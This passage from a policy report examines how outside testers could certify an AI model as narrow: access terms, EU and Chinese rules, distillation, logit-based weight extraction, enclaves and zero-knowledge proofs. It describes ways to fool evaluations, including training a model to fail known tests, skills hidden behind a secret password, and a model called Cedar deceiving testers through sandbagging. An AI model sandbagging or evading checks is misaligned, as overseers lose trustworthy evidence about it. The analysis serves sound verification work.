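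OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A halt would need different terms, because a company could train a model above the limit and never release it, and a certifier under the same restriction could not tell anyone outside the company the result.

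Apollo Research also agreed, in terms Mowshowitz quotes, not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If an engineer at the drug company mentioned that training had actually started from a general language model, a tester under these terms would need the company's formal confirmation, or evidence from the code or logs, before publishing it.

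OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

### Access under the EU's AI Act

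Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model without relying on the provider's voluntary cooperation. The Commission can do this to check that the provider complies with the Act, if the provider's documents are not enough to show this. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks to the Union as a whole. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

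Under Article 92, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must give reasons and a deadline, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article doesn't mention weights, activations or fine-tuning. "Further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover them, but a provider could dispute that. The article leaves the detailed arrangements to separate implementing rules.

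This power applies only to general-purpose models, so it does not cover narrow ones. The Act defines general-purpose models as those that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treated more than 10^23 FLOP of training, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It said that models for playing chess or modelling the weather, for example, would not count, however much computing their training used.

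The EU already distinguishes between narrow and general models, and lets developers decide first which kind they have. The drug company's model exceeds the computing threshold and writes short answers in English, so the Commission could presume that it was general-purpose. The company could reply that the model handles only proteins. An evaluation could answer the question, but the two sides would be arguing over it before they had agreed that the Commission was entitled to carry one out.

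Annex VII of the Act deals with certain high-risk AI systems, some of which are quite narrow. It covers checks by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. As adopted in 2024, the Act also applied the rules on access below to AI in products such as medical devices that need an outside assessment. They set out an order:

1. The notified body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
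2. It can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory.
3. It can see the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, after all other reasonable means have failed, and on a reasoned request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

The EU's order reverses the one in Charnock and colleagues' levels, and putting the data first suits a narrowness certificate better. Its weakness is the third step, which reserves the parameters for a last resort. A tester has to fine-tune the model to detect suppression, but the company could argue that some other test would do. Fine-tuning through an interface might avoid this argument if the regulator classed it as an ordinary test under the second step.

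The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. A halt applies to training, so inspectors enforcing it would need access at a stage that EU law may not cover.

### China's rules on data and testing

China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider under inspection to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give inspectors the technical support and data they need. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not systems that a company develops without offering them to that public.

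A technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 sets numerical requirements for reviewing training data and model answers. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software using keyword lists or classifiers checks a further random sample of at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable. Reviewers also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company can do all this itself or hire an outside body. The requirements are mainly meant to control content, including political content, so they don't measure a model's range of abilities.

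The same method would work for narrowness, but with different numbers. If source code makes up 0.1% of the documents in the drug company's dataset, the chance that 4,000 random documents contain no code is 0.999^4000, or about 2%. If the share is 0.01%, the chance rises to 67%. In a dataset of five trillion tokens, 0.01% would still be about 500 million tokens of code, assuming documents of similar length. That is more text than O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attempt to restore a missing subject.

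The software check is much more powerful because a tenth of the dataset would contain about 50 million tokens of code, and a simple classifier would be very unlikely to miss them all. A certifier could run the same classifier on the entire dataset, and would need to raise the threshold from 98% to nearly 100%. The check would still miss code disguised as protein sequences.

### Contracts, vetted staff and company premises

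Regulators in Europe and China can rely on their own courts and officials. Anthropic and OpenAI gave access voluntarily, and the conditions they set suggest why they were willing to share more.

Anthropic gave a small METR team access under an enforceable contract. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic separated the team from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all in or near San Francisco, so a company could sue locally if a tester leaked its secrets. The testers also use the companies' devices on the companies' premises, which makes it harder to copy files and easier to see who has opened them. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar precautions, including temporary accounts and escorts for visitors, and note that other industries use them routinely.

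How testers should be paid is less settled. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, although it would prefer a pooled fund or government funding, neither of which exists yet. A firm that depended on income from narrowness certificates would have a reason to find its clients' models narrow, so a regulator would be wise to choose and pay the tester itself.

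These testers looked for dangerous abilities or misbehaviour in general models, which nobody doubts can program, and none set out to show that a model was narrow. One of their findings came close to a claim of narrowness. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low in July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and much less to safeguards or training. A certificate requires the same kind of claim about the limits of a model's abilities. METR also doubted that the methods in Anthropic's report would reliably have detected a high risk had there been one.

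A certifier would need much the same desk, contract and clearance as METR's team, but it would ask for different files: the starting weights, the full list of datasets, the filters, the architecture and the computing logs. It would have less use for records of how the model behaves inside the company. It would also have more leverage than an embedded evaluator does today, because a regulator can withhold the exemption until the company hands over the files. When OpenAI turns down a request from Transluce, Transluce can only complain to executives and the board committee and report the refusal publicly.

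## What each kind of access gives away

A company may refuse a tester access because it has something to hide or because it sincerely fears that the tester will take its secrets. Security research and recent incidents give some idea of how much a company could lose through each form of access.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can query a model can copy some of its ability without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests and trains a weaker model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and a competitor can do it too.

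In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, as Uren reported in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). In September, it published larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

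| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't simply be added together.

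That month, three US security agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory on distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies that they said had copied from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common practice, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears", as Stan reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according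 to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Some researchers had already objected in July that there was no evidence of distillation behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 and pointed to the model's technical innovations, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026).

Anthropic's figures come from its own account records, which outsiders can't check. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a model learned from them, although Anthropic says fewer exchanges produced a significant gain in its own experiments.

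A certification test involves far fewer queries. The 3,000 programming requests sent to the drug company's protein model would be less than a five-thousandth of the exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation, and most of the answers would be refusals or bad code. Small models are easier to copy. The AI auditor in the stroke experiment closely imitated two neural networks using queries alone, so a thorough test of a model like that could give away most of its maker's product.

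Defences against distillation can also spoil a test. The three agencies advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and a tester who sends thousands of similar requests looks much like one. Testers also want to read a model's unedited reasoning, which many of the alleged copiers also sought. Anthropic withheld Claude's raw reasoning and returned a coded reference to it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into full text in a new session. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds. A certifier would need an account exempt from such measures. It would also have to keep the transcripts secure, because Uren describes a grey market in which resellers sell logs of requests and answers to Chinese model makers.

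### What output probabilities expose

Grey-box access can also reveal part of a model's design. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues were the first to extract precise information of this kind from commercial language models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). The interfaces they attacked returned output probabilities, so the access was grey-box in this report's terms, although they call the models black-box.

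The attack uses the last layer of the network. This layer takes a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, and multiplies it by a table of weights to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The table has only h columns, and every set of scores is a mixture of those columns. Once an attacker has collected h independent sets of scores, every new set is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent sets gives the width. With Pythia-1.4B, a public model, the number of independent sets stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width. A further calculation recovers the table, apart from an unknown transformation that mixes its columns.

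Commercial interfaces returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they let users add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could give a few tokens at a time a bonus large enough to put them among the most likely, then read their probabilities and correct for the bonus.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, revealing widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. They warned the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

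The width is useful to a competitor because it often indicates a model's total size. The last layer is a small part of the model. If the protein model is 10,000 numbers wide and has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its last layer holds 500 million of its 100 billion weights, or 0.5%. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) reports that by late 2024, researchers had used queries to steal only isolated parts of large language models, such as the last layer, prompts and the method of picking tokens.

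A model that outputs only the 20 amino acids would be immune to this attack, because lists of 20 scores have at most 20 independent directions, however wide the network is. The drug company's model also writes English, so it lacks this protection. But a certifier only needs the probability the model gives to the correct next token in a few thousand lines of code. If the interface returns one probability per request, measuring a width of 10,000 would take roughly 100 million requests, so an ordinary query limit could protect the company's design.

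### Using the weights and copying them

The risk of white-box access depends mostly on whether the tester can take the weights away. A tester supervised on the developer's machines can use every technique that Casper and colleagues list except copying the weights. But a copy lets a suspicious tester run the model on trusted machines, without wondering whether the developer has swapped it or altered the results.

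Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the owner permanently loses control of the model. The protein model's 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Anyone who has the file can run the model, retrain it and pass it on. They could also fine-tune it on whatever the company had left out. Training the model cost about $10 million in computing at the price used earlier, but under a halt a copy would be worth more than that, because an uncertified competitor could not legally train its own.

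Supervised use has its own risks. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, catalogues 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. It recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. A tester adds at least one person and one account. Anthropic describes a break-in where criminals used one developer's stolen access token to gain full administrative control of the company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

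The size of the weights helps the owner protect them. If the tester's connection can send out only 10 kilobytes a second, sending 200 gigabytes of weights would take about 230 days, while sending the scores from a fine-tuning test would take a few minutes.

### Recipes that fit in a reader's memory

A slow connection does not protect training methods. The data proportions, training order and settings that worked might fill a few pages, and an expert could remember the useful parts. Developers guard these details closely. Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI, citing competition and safety, left GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method out of its report on the model.

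Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could pass on know-how without meaning to. An expert who has learned that a certain mixture of data works can't unlearn it, and two years later might suggest it to another client without remembering where the idea came from. The first company would have great difficulty proving that its know-how had leaked.

Ordinary documents can disclose a lot, as one alleged leak shows. Anthropic says an employee of a Chinese technology company used what appeared to be DeepSeek's model to analyse internal papers, and that DeepSeek secretly passed the request to Claude. The papers contained the full specifications, organisational structure and strategic goals of a flagship AI programme.

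Some checks on training records expose much more than others. A search for source code can run on the drug company's machines and return a count with a few samples. To replay parts of the training, as in Choi and colleagues' protocol, the tester needs the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The checkpoints are copies of the weights, so a replay exposes nearly everything the company would want to protect. It is also the best check that the records match the model, so the company can't easily offer a less revealing substitute.

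### Secrets particular to narrow models

Much of a chatbot's training text comes from the public web, but a narrow model's training data may be its owner's most valuable property. One example is a drug company's compound library, the collection of molecules it has made or bought for testing. A list of a million molecules with their test results, at 100 bytes each, would take up 100 megabytes, a two-thousandth of the size of the protein model's weights. Failed molecules are valuable too, because a competitor with the list can skip them.

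A leak of patient records harms people who never agreed to the test. Removing names is not enough to protect them. The stroke models used 25 facts about each patient, and someone who already knew a patient's age, blood pressure and hours since the stroke could probably find that patient's record and read the rest.

Hackers have already targeted military vision systems. According to Anthropic, hackers whose methods and targets pointed to Russian state espionage stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They spent several days taking the kit apart and recovered the product's architecture, its list of hardware parts, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. An inspector given the same kit to certify the vision model could learn as much from it.

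Biological data can be dangerous in itself. Anthropic describes a researcher who built an atlas of venom peptides (small proteins) and software to optimise them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered targets for paralysis. Another researcher, working for a national programme, redesigned toxins with Claude's help and asked it to describe a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. Someone evidently considered even the names sensitive, but Anthropic does not say whether the reason was safety, rivalry or harmful intent.

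If a company filtered dangerous proteins out of its data, the list of removed data that the tester needs is a catalogue of dangerous proteins. The tester could instead submit sequences and learn only whether the filter would have removed each one, but an adversary with the same access could rebuild much of the list by submitting many sequences.

### Defence models

The loss of a military secret is harder to remedy than the loss of a trade secret, which a company can price, insure, or sue over. A state may not find out about the loss until a war, and a court can't restore the advantage.

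A defence model's test results may themselves be secret. Suppose a navy wants an exemption for a model that recognises submarines from underwater sound. An enemy who learned that the model scored 95% in calm water and 40% in a storm would know when to move. The training data would reveal which submarines the navy had managed to record and perhaps where its microphones were. Even the number of inputs could indicate how many sensors the system combines. The tester doesn't need to measure how well the model finds submarines to certify it as narrow, so the navy could reasonably refuse that test. But the tester still needs to know what counts as a valid input, and applying for the exemption would itself disclose that the programme exists.

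Intelligence analysts can infer a lot from small pieces of information. Anthropic describes a user in China who used Claude to study foreign microwave weapons, apparently to prepare briefings for senior Communist Party, military or security officials. The user combined more than a dozen open and commercial databases to work out which device one weapon contained and who supplied it. The aims included copying the weapon and developing countermeasures. A test report on a defence model would give such an analyst much better material.

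### What the tester's questions reveal

Information also leaks from the tester to the owner of the machines. Anthropic learned about the microwave project from the user's requests. *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, from Tom's Hardware, describes other requests for help with 16 tools to suppress air defences, aimed at Taiwan, and with anti-torpedo specifications.

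Some users didn't know that an American company could see their questions. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Requests relayed by DeepSeek exposed working login details for a Russian government database linked to the defence ministry. The Chinese outlet Caixin focused on the leak of Chinese users' data in its headline, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

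An inspected company or state would, like Anthropic, have a record of everything the inspectors asked. Questions about a particular way of making a toxin would suggest that the inspectors' government thinks it might work. A hacking exercise that used an unpublished security flaw would disclose the flaw. The tests would also lose value. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the questions can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. The UK AI Security Institute presumably had similar worries when it kept its prompt attack secret from most of the researchers it was working with.

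Deeper tests on the owner's machines reveal more about the tester's methods, since the owner may be able to read the probes, the code and the fine-tuning examples. If fine-tuning teaches the protein model to program, the company's servers will also hold the more general model that the halt was meant to prevent, so the tester should see it deleted before leaving.

Programming tests needn't reveal much, because a certifier can take exercises and example programs from public sources and write some new ones. Disclosure is a more serious problem for tests of AI research and hacking, because the best ones may draw on unpublished government or laboratory work.

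### Safeguards between companies and between states

Casper et al. and Charnock et al. argue that technical, legal and physical safeguards can contain most of the risk to developers. A company can log every file a tester opens, give each tester only the material needed for one task, and keep sensitive papers in a reading room. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. The argument is convincing for a domestic testing firm, which would lose its clients and face a lawsuit if it leaked secrets.

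An inspector from a rival state has different incentives. A government might reward an official who brought home a useful training method, and could soon put the official to work on its own models. The inspected company could not easily sue, and its logs would not show what the inspector had memorized. In the distillation dispute, one government alleged theft, the other denied it and threatened countermeasures, and there was no court that both accepted. This suggests how an accusation against an inspector would go. Anthropic's experience with account bans is also discouraging. It banned a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days.

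Physical safeguards mainly protect the host. Inspectors who must use the host's computers and leave their phones at the door can't easily copy the weights, but they also can't be sure that nobody is recording their work. Their work may be no safer at their hotel. The hackers who stole the drone software also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and used that access to attack the devices of selected guests, including government officials and drone makers.

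Technical limits should work better than contracts when the two sides distrust each other. A connection that sends out only 10 kilobytes a second protects the weights whatever the inspector intends, provided the host controls it. But the inspectors would then have to accept results from equipment controlled by a state they suspect of cheating. Some researchers therefore hope to use secure enclaves or cryptographic proofs that neither side could falsify.

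## Trials of testing a model without disclosing it

Researchers and companies have built and run several systems for testing a model without disclosing it. Most use secure enclaves, which hide a computation from the machine's operator. The developer can load secret weights into an enclave and the tester can load secret questions, and neither has to show them to the other.

### How a test in an enclave works

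Each chip with an enclave holds secret numbers that the manufacturer put there at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign reports about the software it is running. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations that don't trust each other can build a test on these signatures. For the drug company's protein model, it would run roughly as follows:

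1. The company and the tester agree on the software that the enclave will run, from the operating system up. One of them rents the machine and can switch it off, but gets no other privilege.
2. As the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software and signs the hashes. The signed report is called an attestation. It also contains a new public key that belongs to this session only.
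3. Each side requests an attestation and supplies a random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Each side then compares the hashes with those of the agreed software.
4. If they match, the company encrypts the weights and the tester encrypts the questions so that only the enclave can read them, and both upload their files.
5. The enclave runs the model on the questions, sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down. The key that encrypted its memory disappears.

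The machine's operator can't read the memory, because the chip encrypts it, and can't secretly run a different program, because the hashes would change. But an attestation only identifies the software. A program that sent the tester's questions to the drug company would still have a valid hash, so both sides need to read the code before they approve it.

That is a problem when the code is a trade secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions add or multiply tables of numbers, for example, and none can send data out of the enclave. The tester can then be fairly sure that the company's code doesn't leak the questions, without knowing exactly what the code does.

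Both sides still have to trust the chipmaker, which wrote the lowest layers of software and vouches for the keys. The guarantees fail if the chipmaker and the operator work together against one of the users.

### From GPT-2 to a commercial model

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a small trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that both sides used stand-ins for their secrets, with GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. The tester wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and data, which had the right format but invented contents.

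The trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The tester could also see the model's whole architecture. That did no harm with GPT-2, but Anthropic normally withholds the architecture of its own models from evaluators.

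In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that publishes signed test results in a public log. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three standard tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests, with 500 prompts each. The model ran on CPUs because their Amazon enclave had no GPU. For comparison, they ran the same tests on three machines without an enclave.

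| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 8 cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU, mainly because it ran the model on ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to language models. The enclave's own overhead slightly more than doubled the cost. At these rates, 3,000 programs of 500 tokens each would take over nine days and cost $87 in the enclave, compared with about two hours and $1.80 on the GPU. GPUs with their own enclaves should remove most of this gap. Nvidia says the enclave on its H100 slows it by under 5%, although Schnabl and colleagues allow for a fivefold overhead in a finished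 product.

For a narrowness certificate, the scores matter more than the price. To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Scores fell by 7.5 percentage points between the GPU and the enclave because of this compression and a shorter limit on text length. If a tester measured the protein model's programming skill under these conditions, the result could be a false negative.

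In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first such tests in which both sides had real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model that ran on a single H100. One tester, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and other hazards from AILuminate, a collection maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed.

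AVERI received the model's full answers, decrypted them and graded them itself, so more than a score left the enclave. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The published report gives no score, running time or number of prompts, so the trial shows that the procedure works but not how much testing it can handle.

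Trask, Messing and colleagues admit three departures from their design. Google could not rebuild the model's software entirely from open-source parts in the time available, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not read or check against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

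Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the attestation, which is the evidence that the cloud was working properly. An enclave is supposed to protect a user from the machine's operator, but here the operator was also the other party to the test. This was tolerable for AVERI because Google had volunteered. A regulator could make the arrangement considerably better by requiring another company's cloud and checking the attestation itself.

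The other tester was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore. A government body thus tested a foreign company's model without revealing its prompts, which is part of what inspectors from another state would want. But Singapore and Google had no particular reason to suspect each other of cheating.

Medical researchers have used similar technology on models that are closer to narrow. IT Brief New Zealand describes tests of brain tumour models on private MRI scans from institutions in several countries, using H100 enclaves on Google's cloud. Those tests measure how well a model does its declared job. A certifier would want to know what else the model can do. If the model accepts only scans, the certifier would probably learn more about that from the code than from any set of images.

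### When the host is a state

In published attacks, researchers who controlled the hardware have defeated the protection of commercial enclaves. A cloud company has little reason to attempt this, since it would lose customers if anyone found out. A state that hosts foreign inspectors might have a strong reason, and it could keep the machine in a laboratory for as long as it liked.

A developer that read the inspectors' questions could train its models to fail them. If it extracted a chip's private key, it could sign false attestations and make a general model appear to have passed a test that it never took. The inspectors would see a correct signature in both cases.

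Moving the machine to the inspectors' country would only shift the risk to the other side, because the inspectors' government could then try to extract the weights. A data centre that both sides trusted would avoid this choice, but nobody has built one.

The origin of the chip raises the same problem. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese developer would have to believe that no US agency could obtain their keys. An American developer would have similar doubts about a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This would make a false result harder to produce, because every enclave would have to give the same wrong answer. But it would also make the weights easier to steal, since breaking one enclave would be enough. A state might accept that risk for a protein model,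 but probably not for one that recognises submarines.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It does not depend on a chipmaker. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies and divides the field by whether the proof covers training, testing or a single output. A proof of testing shows that a particular model gets the reported score on a declared set of questions.

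The drug company would first publish a commitment, a short string computed from the weights and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the company can't find other weights that fit it. The tester then sends the questions. The company runs the model on its own machines and returns the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The tester checks the proof against the commitment, which takes much less computing than creating the proof.

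Most of a network's calculation consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a method that proves such a multiplication correct without going through every step. Suppose the company claims that a table of activations X, with a rows and n columns, multiplied by a table of weights W, with n rows and b columns, gives the table Y. For a randomly chosen number z, and with rows and columns counted from zero, a correct Y satisfies

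Σᵢ Σⱼ z^(ib+j) Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ z^(ib) Xᵢₖ)(Σⱼ z^j Wₖⱼ)

The left side combines all the entries of Y into one number, and the right side reduces each column of X and each row of W to one number before multiplying them. If any entry of Y is wrong, the two sides can agree for at most ab − 1 values of z, and z comes from a range so large that picking one of them by chance is practically impossible. The proof's calculation grows with an + nb instead of anb. For 1,000 tokens and a 7,000 by 7,000 table of weights, that is about 56 million instead of 49 billion.

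Wang divides the network into small pieces, proves each piece separately and merges the proofs into one. The size of the final proof and the time needed to check it don't depend on the size of the model. Wang designed the system to handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, more than six times as many as the drug company's model might have. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the demonstration didn't involve a secret model. The system converts the model's numbers to integers, so the version the proof covers may behave slightly differently from the one customers use.

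Producing the proofs is the slow part. Peng and colleagues list it among the main obstacles in the field, and they rate the extra running time as moderate to high, compared with low for enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues' own system is slow, and they describe an earlier proof system for test results, by South and colleagues (2024), as orders of magnitude slower.

Certifying a model would require many proofs. If each of 3,000 answers took an hour to prove, one machine would need 125 days, although several could share the work. The tester could reduce the work by having the company commit to all its answers, then demanding proofs for a random 300. If the company had falsified 30 of the 3,000, the sample would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time.

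Unlike an enclave, this arrangement doesn't hide the questions, because the company has to run the model on them, so each set is good for only one test. Secure two-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets the model's owner and the owner of the test data calculate together on scrambled numbers without either seeing the other's input. Soin, Bhatu and colleagues investigated it for testing a vendor's imaging model on hospitals' private data in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*. But Peng and colleagues rate its overhead as high and its ability to show that the calculation was done honestly as limited.

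### What a valid proof leaves open

A correct proof can still mislead the person who relies on it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues examined schemes that certify a model's accuracy, fairness or protection of private data. They point out that most of these schemes prove something about one fixed set of test examples, whereas a buyer wants to know how the model will behave on new ones.

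A developer who knows the test examples in advance can choose training data to suit them, then train the model in the normal way, and every cryptographic check succeeds. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the test set and under 30% on new examples of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the manipulation. Luck and colleagues found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable, often because the designers had planned to use public test sets.

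An applicant for a narrowness certificate would use the same weakness to lower its model's score instead of raising it. It would learn which programming exercises the tester uses, then train the model to fail those and solve others. The proof would correctly show that the model solved 1% of the exercises, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't program.

Luck and colleagues prove that a scheme is safe from this attack if the test data is independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the company must commit to the weights before it sees the questions, and the tester must draw new questions every time. Finding new questions is fairly easy for programming, since a tester can write new exercises or alter old ones. It is harder for AI research, where a good question may take an expert weeks to prepare and can't be reused once the company has seen it. An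 enclave would be better there, because the tester can keep the question secret and use it again.

New questions don't solve the problem of suppressed skills, because the guarantee covers only new examples of the same kind as those in the test. Requests that contain a secret password are a different kind. Cedar, the model that deceived the testers in the sandbagging game, would have received a valid proof of its low scores, but the proof would only have confirmed that Cedar gave those answers, which nobody in the game doubted.

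A company can also get a low score by committing to a broken model, such as one with random weights, which would fail every programming exercise. The proof does not prevent this. The tester should therefore also give the committed model some protein problems. If it does badly on those too, it is probably not the model the company intends to sell.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A commitment matches only one exact set of weights, so it also lets a tester check that the company is still using the model that passed.

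The system designed by Schnabl and colleagues works much like the hash check that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The first enclave publishes a signed record that links the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score. Later, when a customer wants to use the model, the company loads it into another enclave, which hashes the weights again and stops if the result differs from the hash in the record. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the customer's request and the model's test result. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. After an accident, its operator could prove in court that the model driving at the time was the one that had passed the audit.

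Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that an answer came from the committed weights, without special hardware. The company attaches a proof to the answer, and the customer checks it. Proving every answer would be slow, so a regulator might demand proofs for a random sample, chosen after the company has committed to its answers.

The link would help the drug company's customers more than it would help the regulator. A customer who receives an answer with a valid attestation knows which model produced it. The regulator worries about answers that come with no attestation, because the company could copy the certified weights to another machine, fine-tune the copy on source code and use it privately, and no hash would reveal this. The regulator would need a way to know about all the company's large computers, or a rule that the weights may never leave the enclave.

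The hash must also cover the surrounding software, because that software could add a programming manual to every prompt. Schnabl and colleagues' approach can include this software in the attested image.

Even a legitimate update would require a new test, so the time and labor each test takes matter more than in a single inspection. An automated test of fixed questions could run overnight, but a team of human testers could not return every week. Schnabl and colleagues already use an enclave to certify that a compressed model was made from a particular original, and they say the same step could cover fine-tuning. An enclave could then attest that the new version is the certified one plus further training on a declared dataset, and the regulator could decide how thorough the new test should be.

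The same commitment can connect a model to its past if the tester uses it to match the weights to the training records.

### Fine-tuning, activations and open-ended questions

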